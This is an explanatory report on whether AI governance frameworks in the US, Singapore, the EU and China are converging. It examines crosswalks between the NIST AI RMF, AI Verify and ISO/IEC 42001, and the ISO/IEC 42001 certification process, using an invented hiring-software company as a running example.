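# Whether AI governance frameworks are converging or fragmenting across jurisdictions

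## The four frameworks and what convergence would mean

AI governance frameworks are published principles, processes or rules for developing, selling and using artificial intelligence. Some are voluntary and some are law. The United States, Singapore, the European Union and China each have their own, and many companies sell the same AI systems under all four. A company can do most of its compliance work once if the frameworks are converging, but has to repeat it in each jurisdiction if they are fragmenting. Convergence also matters for safety, because a test result or an incident report is of little use abroad if nobody there can interpret it or has reason to trust it.

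Publications differ on whether AI governance frameworks are converging. *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches*, a comparison by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, finds a common concern with safety, transparency and accountability but large differences in legal form. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that the EU, the US and China all rely on risk-based rules and transparency. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a "fragmented and contentious global landscape". These publications disagree less than they seem to. Frameworks with similar aims can impose different legal duties, so a writer who looks mainly at aims will see convergence where one who looks at duties sees fragmentation.

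### The four frameworks

The American framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. It is voluntary and covers every sector. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains its staff. Under "map", it works out what a system is for and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it tests for those risks and tracks them, and under "manage", it decides what to do about them. Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems. Organisations may pick the ones that suit them, since NIST does not intend them as a checklist. NIST also leaves each organisation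 to decide how much risk to accept, within whatever law applies to it.

Singapore also relies on voluntary guidance, but its guidance is closer to a test. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the country's data protection regulator launched AI Verify in May 2022, and an update in May 2025 extended it to generative AI. It has 11 principles, including fairness and transparency, and each comes with desired outcomes, processes that should achieve them, and evidence that a company followed those processes. The online checklist in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks, 17 of them on safety and only one on explainability. It comes with software tools for testing the models themselves. Singapore also has a separate series of model governance frameworks, which give advice on running AI responsibly. The newest covers AI agents, systems that plan and act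 on their own, and builds on a general framework from 2020, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA had revised the agent framework by May 2026, adding case studies from companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

The EU AI Act is a law that has been in force since August 2024 and is binding across the Union. It has four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, must meet the strictest product requirements, including activity logs and a high level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Chatbots have transparency duties and spam filters have no specific duties, according to *What are the emerging regulations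 to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). Further rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. The duties take effect in stages, and those for hiring software now start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement that National Law Review reported in 2026.

China has no single AI law. Chee describes a mix of binding regulations, narrower measures and technical standards, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Separate regulations have covered recommendation algorithms since 2022 and public generative AI services since 2023. Providers must register services that could sway public opinion before launching them, label AI-generated content and keep out prohibited content. Some technical standards, notably on labelling, are also mandatory. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes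 a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers flaws inherent in the technology, harms from its use, and wider social effects such as job losses. It grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

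Committees of experts from industry, government and research write the technical standards that sit beneath these frameworks. The international committee for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation must run its processes and not how well a product must perform. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. China's TC260 sits under the Cyberspace Administration, so the people who write the standards answer to the same office as the people who write the regulations.

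A standard gains force only when something binding refers to it, such as a contract, a purchasing rule or a statute. The EU has the most formal procedure. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard" to support a particular law. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that products following it meet the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Companies may still prove compliance another way, so the standard remains voluntary in law, though the alternative is likely to be slower and less certain. Article 40 also directs those who write the standards to take account of international ones, but only where these are "consistent with Union values". European committees can therefore bring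 SC 42's work into European law or decline to.

China has a quicker way to make its guidance binding. TC260 published the first version of its framework in September 2024. Four months later it had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by autumn 2025 some of those on labelling were in effect. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, liken the Chinese framework to NIST's, since both are guidance that could feed into later rules, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 was recruiting organisations to draft a standard on grading risk. The United States and Singapore have no comparable process, so their guidance becomes binding only if legislatures, sector regulators or customers make it so.

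### Four levels of compatibility

Interoperability is the degree to which work done under one framework can be used under another, even if the frameworks differ. It can usefully be split into four levels, each with its own test.

| Level | What counts as convergence | What counts as fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | A key word picks out the same systems or risks in both places | One word has two meanings, or has no equivalent on the other side |
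| Mapped requirements | A requirement has a counterpart of similar depth in the other framework | It has no counterpart, or one that shares only its topic |
| Accepted evidence | Authorities in one place accept an audit or test from the other without a repeat | Each place insists on its own audit or test |
| Equivalent legal duties | Obeying the law in one place amounts to obeying the matching law in the other | The duties differ, contradict each other or exist on one side only |

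An invented Canadian company, Lanyard, illustrates the levels. It sells employers a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list of candidates. It now wants customers in the United States, Singapore, the EU and China.

**Shared terms.** Lanyard starts by describing its system, and it could reuse most of that description everywhere. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the international standard on AI vocabulary and from the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries. The EU Act's definition is very close to NIST's. Both cover machine-based systems with some degree of autonomy that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The EU definition also requires the system to infer from its input how to produce them, which could exclude some simple rule-based software. Lanyard's tool is an AI system under both definitions.

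The frameworks differ more in what they mean by "risk". NIST combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. In the EU, "high-risk" is a legal category, and Lanyard's tool falls into it because of its purpose. The European Commission's worked examples classify a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, but not one that only schedules interviews. If Lanyard ran a careful assessment on NIST's lines and found little risk, the tool would still be high-risk in the EU. TC260 grades a system by its application, level of intelligence and scale. The University of Turku's finding that every side has a risk-based approach is true of the general method, which is to put the most effort where the danger is greatest, but two regulators could still classify Lanyard's tool differently.

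The word "safety" has a similar problem. A Chinese expert quoted in China Daily presents version 2.0 as a response to international concepts such as trustworthy AI, and it includes an appendix on trustworthy AI. But Sheehan and Singer point out that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been control over politically sensitive content. Much of a Chinese safety assessment may therefore cover political content that an American one would not examine.

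**Mapped requirements.** Suppose Lanyard writes a procedure under which a recruiter reviews each ranking, may override it, and records why. NIST has a subcategory on documenting human oversight, and AI Verify has a principle on human oversight. The EU Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and TC260's principles call for humans to keep the final decision. With a crosswalk, a table that pairs related parts of two frameworks, Lanyard could enter each market with a decent draft of its paperwork.

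How much work a company can reuse depends on how closely the requirements match. *AI Verify Testing Framework* includes a check that companies tell the people affected by a decision which factors led to it and whether a machine made it wholly or in part. NIST has an entry on transparency risks, and a crosswalk could fairly match the two. Yet a company could document its transparency risks thoroughly, as NIST suggests, without writing to any rejected applicants. The AI Verify Foundation has reported that a mapping between the Singaporean and American frameworks makes it easier for businesses to meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries". The mapping probably does save them effort, but both frameworks are voluntary, so "obligations" overstates what they require.

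**Accepted evidence.** Lanyard next pays a laboratory in Singapore to test whether its tool ranks men and women alike. This is a form of conformity assessment, which means any testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether something meets a requirement. If the laboratory is accredited, an official body has confirmed that it is competent to do the work. For hiring tools, the Act leaves conformity assessment to the provider's own internal control, without an outside assessor (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*). Lanyard can therefore put the Singaporean report in its own file and rely on it, but the European authority that later inspects the file has no duty to give the report any weight. Convergence at this level requires somebody on the other side to accept foreign evidence, so a company's freedom to submit it is not enough.

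According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a company preparing for the EU AI Act can reuse much of the work and evidence behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate does not establish conformity with the Act. Only a harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity.

**Equivalent legal duties.** Lanyard can reuse least here. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* notes that a foreign company may be directly subject to the Act if its tool assesses candidates in Europe, so having no office there does not exempt Lanyard. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Colorado has replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI with a narrower one. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector rules. China's regulations depend on the type of service. The 2023 measures, which include rules on training data and content, would apply if Lanyard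 offered the public a generative chatbot for job seekers, but hiring alone does not trigger them.

Laws can impose different duties without conflicting. A law that permits a company to collect more data does not punish it for collecting less, so it is hard to see how a healthcare algorithm that satisfies EU data rules "may violate US state laws permitting broader biometric data collection", as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* warns. Where laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. Lawyers call the worldwide spread of European rules by this means the Brussels effect, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* counts on it. It makes companies behave alike but leaves the laws as different as before. A true conflict would arise if, say, one government ordered Lanyard to hand over its candidates' data for inspection and another forbade it to send that data abroad,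 because the company could not obey both, however careful it was.

Two frameworks can converge at one level and diverge at another, and they need not converge in a fixed order. NIST and Singapore could match all their requirements and still have no equivalent legal duties, because neither framework imposes any. That shared absence is best not counted as convergence, since there are no duties to compare. The EU and China have both passed laws requiring labels on AI-generated content, so their legal duties are converging on that point, although they use different words for risk and a similar duty does not commit either side to accepting the other's tests.

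Convergence also implies change over time, so showing it requires comparing the frameworks on at least two dates. Frameworks that match today can diverge when one is rewritten. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* now opens with a notice that it is being revised, and the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One of AI Verify's 11 principles is inclusive growth and environmental well-being, and the revision may leave fewer provisions in the NIST framework that correspond to it.

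## The crosswalks between NIST, Singapore and ISO

In October 2023 the United States and Singapore announced that they had made their AI governance frameworks "interoperable". They had produced a three-page crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), a press release from Singapore's digital ministry, describes the crosswalk as the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another. The two governments presented it in Washington, at the first meeting of a dialogue on new technologies, and expected it to make both frameworks clearer to companies and cheaper to follow.

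Singapore and NIST began cooperating around 2022, when Singapore had just released AI Verify and NIST was still holding public working groups on its own framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*. The think tank describes the crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a company meet the criteria of the other. Thirteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and the Singaporean ride-hailing firm Grab, met officials alongside the Washington dialogue and agreed that governments should cooperate to reduce fragmentation.

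### The other mappings

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the agency's public list of mappings to its framework, has twelve entries.

| Date | Counterpart to the NIST framework | Provider | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OECD recommendation, proposed EU AI Act, two US government documents | NIST | One government |
| January 2023 | ISO/IEC 23894, final draft (superseded) | NIST | One government |
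| April 2023 | Framework to Build Trust in AI | BSA, a software industry group | Private body |
| October 2023 | AI Verify | NIST | Two governments jointly |
| December 2023 | Taxonomy of trustworthiness | University of California, Berkeley | University |
| April 2024 | ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 | INCITS, an American standards committee | Private body |
| April and September 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (terms, then concepts) | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Japan, with NIST's name also on the tables |
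| December 2024 | Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI | TTA, a Korean standards body | One side |
| May 2025 | AI Verify, for NIST's generative AI profile | IMDA | One side |
| August 2025 | ISO/IEC 23894, revised | INCITS | Private body |
| August 2025 | ISO/IEC 42005, draft | INCITS | Private body |
| Undated | ISO/IEC 42001, final draft | Microsoft | Private body |

The list has no Chinese framework. Its only entry on European law uses the proposed AI Act and dates from almost a year and a half before the EU adopted the final text. So the mappings connect voluntary frameworks and international standards to one another, and barely cover the two jurisdictions in this comparison that have binding AI rules.

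NIST staff check that a submitted crosswalk reflects the NIST framework accurately, contains no advertising, and concerns a resource that anyone can use free online. A listing does not mean that NIST endorses the contents or that one document fully covers the other. The free-access condition is hard to reconcile with the five entries on ISO/IEC standards, because ISO generally sells its standards. Readers have to buy the text to check the ISO half of a row.

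The May 2025 crosswalk is far more detailed than the one from 2023. It covers NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement that suggests actions for managing risks such as fabricated content. All 212 actions in the table have at least one counterpart in AI Verify (NIST, 2025). The crosswalk's stated purpose is to help organisations align their work with American and Singaporean "recommendations".

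The August 2025 tables cover two ISO/IEC standards that give only guidance, ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing how an AI system affects people. Singapore also made a mapping that is not on NIST's list. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* pairs AI Verify with the controls in an annex of ISO/IEC 42001, but omits the main clauses, which contain the requirements for the management system.

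### GOVERN 1, item by item

The first row of the 2023 crosswalk shows how loosely the word "interoperable" can be used. GOVERN 1 is the NIST category that covers whether an organisation has working and transparent policies for managing its AI risks. NIST (2023) pairs it with items under nine AI Verify headings: transparency, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, human oversight and organisational considerations.

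The table gives only item numbers, so it is hard to interpret without the Singaporean checklist. Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) reprints the rows with the text of each item. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) also contains the June 2023 checklist. In that version, the item numbers under the first eight headings correspond to 20 separate checks. The checklist has no heading for organisational considerations.

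GOVERN 1 itself has seven subcategories. Sorting the 20 checks under them gives a rough picture of the fit.

| Subcategory of GOVERN 1 | Nearest checks in the row | What the checks leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Legal requirements | Policy on data protection law; review of data practices against rules and standards | Law on subjects other than data |
| 1.2 Trustworthiness built into policies | Checks on security, robustness and fairness | Explainability |
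| 1.3 Effort matched to risk tolerance | Assessment of how likely and how severe harm would be | Deciding how much risk is tolerable |
| 1.4 Risk process set out in transparent policies | Written reasons for risk decisions, for regulators and auditors | A process for the whole organisation |
| 1.5 Regular review of the risk process | A reviewer for each model after launch; continuous monitoring | Review of the process, as distinct from the model |
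| 1.6 Inventory of AI systems | None | The inventory |
| 1.7 Safe decommissioning | Secure disposal of data and model | Anyone who still depends on the system |

Suppose Lanyard, the invented Canadian company whose tool ranks job applicants, completes all 20 checks. It now has a record of the statistical pattern of its tool's inputs and outputs, so it can notice if a retrained model drifts. It monitors incoming requests for signs of attack and keeps watching its fairness metrics after launch. This is solid evidence that Lanyard runs one tool with care. But Lanyard may still have no list of its AI systems, and may have forgotten the chatbot its support desk bought last year. On a plain reading, it would then not have met GOVERN 1.

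Starting from the American side works no better. Lanyard could write an excellent company-wide policy, keep a full inventory and review both every year, which would satisfy much of GOVERN 1. But AI Verify relies on documentary evidence for each check, and a policy telling product teams to monitor their models doesn't provide a log of what they found. Lanyard would have a head start on perhaps a third of the 20 checks, and would still have to do most of the technical ones.

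It is also hard to decide what it means to have "done" AI Verify, because it has no pass mark. In the sample report, an invented company with a model for predicting loan defaults answers "yes" to 32 of 85 checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24, and the checklist still counts as complete. The company answers "yes" to only five of the 20 checks that correspond to GOVERN 1. The crosswalk doesn't indicate whether five are enough, or which of the 20 matter most.

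The crosswalk also leaves out the most distinctive part of AI Verify, its software tests for fairness, robustness and explainability. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that NIST has no testing toolkit to pair them with. The tests could still be useful under the NIST framework. For example, NIST suggests comparing a system's error rates across groups of people, which AI Verify's fairness test does.

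### Two rows of the ISO/IEC 42001 table

Microsoft's table, which NIST hosts, maps ISO/IEC 42001 to each of NIST's 72 subcategories, and all of them have a counterpart. One of them, subcategory 1.6, covers the inventory that AI Verify lacked in 2023. The table matches it to five ISO controls on documenting an AI system's resources: documentation in general, data, tools, computing power and people.

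The two sides overlap only partly. An inventory lists a company's AI systems, while resource records describe what each system depends on. If Lanyard documented the resources of every system, it would have one file per system and could compile an inventory from the files in an afternoon, which a fair assessor might accept. An assessor would have less reason to accept an inventory in place of resource records, because a bare list of systems has no information about data, tools or staff.

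The match in the next row is much weaker. Subcategory 1.7 covers procedures for retiring AI systems safely, and its only counterpart is the ISO control "AI system operation and monitoring". A company can monitor a system without any plan for retiring it. AI Verify comes closer to NIST than the ISO standard does, because it includes a check on disposing of data and models securely. Yet both rows look the same in Microsoft's table, so a hurried compliance officer would treat both subcategories as covered.

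The table also has mistakes. Control B.2.2 appears as "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and subcategory GOVERN 5.2 appears twice with different counterparts. These mistakes do little harm by themselves, but they suggest that nobody has checked the table closely since Microsoft made it. Microsoft also worked from the final draft of the standard, and NIST lists no version based on the text that ISO and IEC published in December 2023.

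### What the tables cannot show

Most of the crosswalks have no blanks, which looks like good news and probably is not. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* is an exception. INCITS found no counterpart for 8 of NIST's 19 categories:

- all four MANAGE categories
- workforce diversity (GOVERN 3)
- third-party software and data (GOVERN 6 and MAP 4)
- the choice of metrics (MEASURE 1)

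The gaps make sense, since a standard on assessing impacts does not cover how to respond to those impacts. They also make this the most useful of the ISO tables, because a company can see at once where the standard will not help.

The lack of blanks elsewhere depends partly on how loosely the mapper defines a match. In the May 2025 table, 16 of NIST's actions map to one AI Verify item, which concerns tracing where generated content came from and how people have altered it. Four actions on environmental impact map to another. Each match may be reasonable, but a company that satisfies one Singaporean item has not necessarily carried out all 16 NIST actions.

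Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), a private mapping of the NIST framework to a catalogue of security controls, labels each match between a NIST category and a control with the type of relationship and a numerical strength. For example, GOVERN 1 falls wholly within one control, with a score of 10, and only intersects with another, with a score of 8. The scores are judgements, but readers can dispute them. The crosswalks with AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 on NIST's site have no such labels. Neither crosswalk reports a trial in which a company did the work under one framework and an outside assessor then judged it under the other.

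A table organised around NIST's headings tends to hide what the NIST framework lacks. NIST publishes the revised mapping to ISO/IEC 23894 with a note in which INCITS reports that the ISO clause on communication and consultation has no counterpart in the NIST framework. This is debatable, because INCITS matches a different clause, on setting up communication and consultation, to GOVERN, and NIST has a category on engaging with the people whom AI affects.

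Crosswalks also go out of date without any visible sign. When Singapore extended AI Verify to generative AI, it renumbered the checklist. Item 1.1.1 was a policy on data protection law in 2023, but in the AI Verify Foundation's current version it is a policy on communicating with consumers. Item 4.1.1 used to be an assessment of how much harm a system could do, and now covers safety tests of generative models. Item 3.14.1 no longer exists. NIST's site still offers the 2023 table, so anyone who reads its GOVERN 1 row beside today's checklist will look up the wrong items.

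### The case for making them anyway

Defenders of crosswalks say they lower costs and provide a common language. The case for lower costs is plausible but untested. With the 2023 table, Lanyard could find the AI Verify heading for its human review procedure in minutes instead of reading 85 checks. But neither the governments nor the Future of Privacy Forum gives a figure for the savings. The forum also hopes that companies might one day use the frameworks interchangeably, which goes well beyond what the GOVERN 1 row supports.

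The text of AI Verify itself is better evidence of the common language. The current checklist has an item on tracking risks that are hard to assess with "currently available measurement techniques or where metrics are not yet available", a phrase from subcategory 3.2 of NIST's MEASURE function. Another item, on scientific integrity in testing, repeats most of a NIST subcategory nearly word for word, and a third borrows NIST's list of sources for estimating impact, such as past uses and public incident reports. None of this wording was in the June 2023 checklist.

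Singapore has also closed the gap in GOVERN 1. Its checklist now has an item on identifying and tracking AI-related assets, which the May 2025 crosswalk pairs with NIST's three actions on inventories. This is convergence in the strict sense, because the two frameworks are closer than they were at the earlier date, but only Singapore's text changed. The crosswalk may not have caused the change, though the two agencies very likely noticed the gap when they compared their documents line by line. One drawback is that Singapore has tied some of its wording to a version of the NIST framework that NIST is revising.

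West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington think tank, compared AI Verify, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework in 2025 and reached a more modest conclusion than "interoperable". Using NIST's four functions as common categories, they found that the three overlap heavily in how they approach and reduce risk but differ in how specific they are. They conclude that the frameworks complement each other, because together they range from risk management through system testing to formal certification. If so, a company that has finished with one still has work to do under the others. Their recommendations, such as building on established principles and anticipating new technology, are sensible but too general to settle any particular row of a crosswalk. Organizing the comparison by NIST's functions also makes anything that doesn't fit them harder to see.

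### A single taxonomy for three frameworks

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, by the programme manager Vinod Dhiman, is more critical of the tables. It argues that matching controls one by one hides differences that rewording cannot remove. One is legal status, since a law, a certifiable standard and voluntary guidance cannot replace one another. Another is what each document governs. The EU AI Act applies to systems and to the companies that supply or use them, ISO/IEC 42001 to an organisation's management system, and the NIST framework to risk management across a system's life. The GOVERN 1 row has this second problem, because most of the Singaporean checks concern one model while the American category concerns the whole organisation.

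Dhiman built his alternative by reading the official texts and the literature that compares them. He extracted the concepts each document uses, such as roles, controls and types of evidence, and matched them across the three. He then organized the result both by layer and by domain. The five layers are each framework's purpose, what it governs, how it treats risk, which controls it uses and what counts as evidence. The eight domains, which include data, human oversight and third parties, hold the practical content. Each control links back to its sources in all three documents and forward to its evidence, so a company could update the European part when a deadline moves and leave the rest alone.

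One of his worked examples is a tool that decides which medical scans a radiologist should read first. The hospital's supplier does a single risk exercise and files the result under the EU's requirement for a risk management system, two NIST functions and the ISO impact assessment. It records the three conclusions about how risky the tool is separately because they can differ, as they might for Lanyard's tool. This is the best idea in the paper, and an ordinary crosswalk has no column for these separate conclusions.

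There is less evidence on whether the crosswalks save effort. Dhiman identifies five areas where the three documents agree in substance: attention to a system's whole life cycle, risk management, documentation, human oversight and the supply chain. He illustrates his method with two examples, but he has not tried the taxonomy on a real company's systems, and he leaves measuring how much duplication it removes to later work.

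### What Canadian law adds

Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, adapts the NIST framework as a guide to the law in Canada, which has no general AI statute but has federal rules for government departments and a growing set of provincial laws. Etemad, who works at the Canadian firm Scitus Solutions, collects the requirements of each law, notes where they overlap or conflict, and assigns them to a single catalogue of controls. Etemad keeps NIST's four functions and seven characteristics of trustworthy AI as headings.

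Most of the legal detail has to be added to the NIST framework. A federal directive, for example, requires government departments to complete an impact assessment that assigns each system one of four levels, and the level determines the safeguards. At the third level, Etemad's scheme includes outside review under the federal rules, an accountability framework for Ontario, a stricter privacy assessment for Quebec and extra accuracy checks for Alberta. He could organize these duties under the NIST framework, but he could not have derived any of them from it.

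Hiring in Quebec is one of Etemad's three scenarios, and it fits Lanyard well. Quebec's privacy law, Law 25, regulates automated decisions that use personal information and includes a duty to disclose them. Such a notice clearly belongs under NIST's transparency outcomes. A company that follows NIST faithfully might still never send one, for the same reason that it might never write to a rejected applicant in Singapore, but in Quebec the omission could break the law.

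The catalogue grew from 31 controls in June 2025 to 57 in July 2026. Etemad added some of the 26 new controls in response to new threats to AI agents and their supply chains, so Canadian law does not explain all of the growth. There is no independent evidence that the scheme works. The scenarios are illustrations, not accounts of organisations that used it, and the claim that separate assessments for each jurisdiction take 12 to 16 weeks is based on unnamed organisations.

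The pace of change is easier to verify. Between the two versions, Manitoba passed a law on public-sector AI and the federal government confirmed that it would not revive its abandoned general AI bill. Ontario enacted its own law on public-sector AI in November 2024, but the provisions on AI still lacked regulations in July 2026, so Etemad had no detailed duties there to map.

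## ISO/IEC 42001 and its adoption

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard SC 42 published in December 2023, is probably the closest thing in AI governance to a common text that countries could all adopt. A crosswalk, by contrast, tries to connect separate national documents. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can follow the standard and have outside auditors certify that it does. India adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards published it as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024).

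### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO's other management system standards, such as the one on information security, have the same clause numbers and titles, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its system to AI. Lanyard would work through the clauses roughly like this.

| Clause | Requirement | What Lanyard might produce |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify the organisation's role, the parties with a stake in its AI, and the scope of the management system | A scope statement covering its ranking tool |
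| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility | A policy that the chief executive has approved |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks and impacts, choose controls, set objectives | Two assessments and a list of controls |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Training records for its engineers |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at set intervals or when significant changes are coming | A new assessment before it sells the tool to hospitals |
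| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the management system, audit it internally and review it | An internal audit report |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | A record of each failure and its remedy |

Most of the difficult decisions fall under clause 6. Lanyard begins by writing its own risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it won't. For example, it might accept the tool shortlisting women up to 5% less often than equally qualified men. It then identifies the risks, estimates how serious and how likely each one is, compares the results with its criteria and decides which to deal with first. It considers consequences for itself, such as a lawsuit, as well as for applicants and society.

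The standard also requires Lanyard to assess the tool's potential effects on individuals, groups and societies, leaving aside its own interests. The assessment must cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone ranked below tenth without opening their CVs. It must also take account of where customers use the tool and the law there, and Lanyard must consider the results when it assesses its risks. But the standard doesn't list unacceptable impacts or set a score above which Lanyard would have to withdraw the tool. Lanyard's own managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any remaining risk.

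Annex A lists 38 controls under nine headings, including policies, data, suppliers and customers. Most involve defining, documenting or establishing something. The control on verification, for instance, requires Lanyard to document how it checks the tool and by what criteria. Annex B gives guidance on each control, and for this one it suggests criteria such as acceptable error rates, which Lanyard sets itself. If the tool misses those rates, Lanyard should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" under the guidance, which leaves it wide discretion to go ahead with the tool.

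A company does not have to use all 38 controls, and it may add its own. It first determines which controls its risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any it needs. It lists the controls it has included and excluded, with reasons, in a "statement of applicability". Lanyard could reasonably leave out some of the controls on using AI systems, because its customers' recruiters use the tool and its own staff do not. Excluding the control on societal impacts would be harder to justify if many employers in one city filtered applicants with the tool.

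Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls. A customer who wants to know what a certificate means in practice should ask for the statement of applicability, but may not get it, because the company only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

### From application to certificate

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates, with accreditation from national authorities. Certifiers of any management system follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems. India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, has put both sets of rules into a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Under these rules, Lanyard would go through the following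 steps.

Lanyard starts by proposing a scope, perhaps "design, development and support of CV-ranking software", which excludes the chatbot its support desk bought last year. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. That should stop Lanyard from leaving out the team that trains the ranking model, but it can probably still leave out the chatbot, which is a separate system. Lanyard must also disclose whether a consultant helped it prepare, and which one.

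Before the audit, Lanyard must tell the certifier whether it wants to withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit properly without that material. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until Lanyard grants access.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read Lanyard's policies and assessments and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2 they look for evidence that the system works and that Lanyard "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They interview staff, watch people work and examine records, all on a sample basis. If Lanyard's procedure calls for a bias test whenever it retrains the model, and the auditors find no record of a test in March, they report a nonconformity and cite their evidence. They may not suggest a remedy, since that would amount to consulting, so Lanyard has to find the cause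 and correct it.

A minor nonconformity does not block the certificate if the certifier accepts Lanyard's plan for fixing it. For a major one, the certifier must verify the correction first, and if it can't do so within six months, it must repeat stage 2. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lists Lanyard's name, the scope, the expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also include a notice that it does not authorise product labelling. Lanyard can mention the certificate on its website, but it cannot put the certifier's mark on its software as if the auditors had approved the rankings.

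Certification normally runs in three-year cycles. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months of its decision. These audits need not cover the whole system, but the auditors always review complaints, changes and what Lanyard did about earlier nonconformities. A recertification audit follows in the third year. If Lanyard persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses the surveillance audits, the certifier must suspend the certificate.

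### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of the auditors

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits, and must have completed ten audit days or three full management system audits within the past five years. According to NABCB, the team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls and applicable AI laws, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

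Strict independence rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out their internal audits under another name. The certifier also cannot contract the certification audit out to another firm. ISO/IEC (2025) includes a binding annex on audit time, which prevents certifiers from winning business by offering very quick audits.

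The technical requirement is lower, at one year of AI-related work. That is enough to judge whether Lanyard follows its procedures, and probably enough to notice a badly designed bias test. It is much less obviously enough to judge a developer's plan for testing whether a large model could help someone build a weapon. Team leaders need experience of three AI audits under a seasoned AI auditor, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits can count instead. Many of the first certificates may therefore come from teams whose leaders know information security best, which is understandable because nobody can have years of experience auditing against a new standard.

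### How many certificates there are, and who holds them

There seems to be no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, worldwide or by country. ISO surveys certificates every year, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards covered in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by a certification company. The summary lists about 1.47 million certificates for quality management and 96,709 for information security. In October 2025, the 2024 figures were also the newest in the accreditation forum's own database, IAF CertSearch (2025).

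Any future count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates will need careful interpretation. In GlobalSTD's summary, the number of quality management certificates rises from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. A standard that companies have used for decades would not normally grow by three quarters in a year, so the survey's coverage probably changed. A similar change could easily hide or exaggerate the growth of ISO/IEC 42001, which is new and has few certificates.

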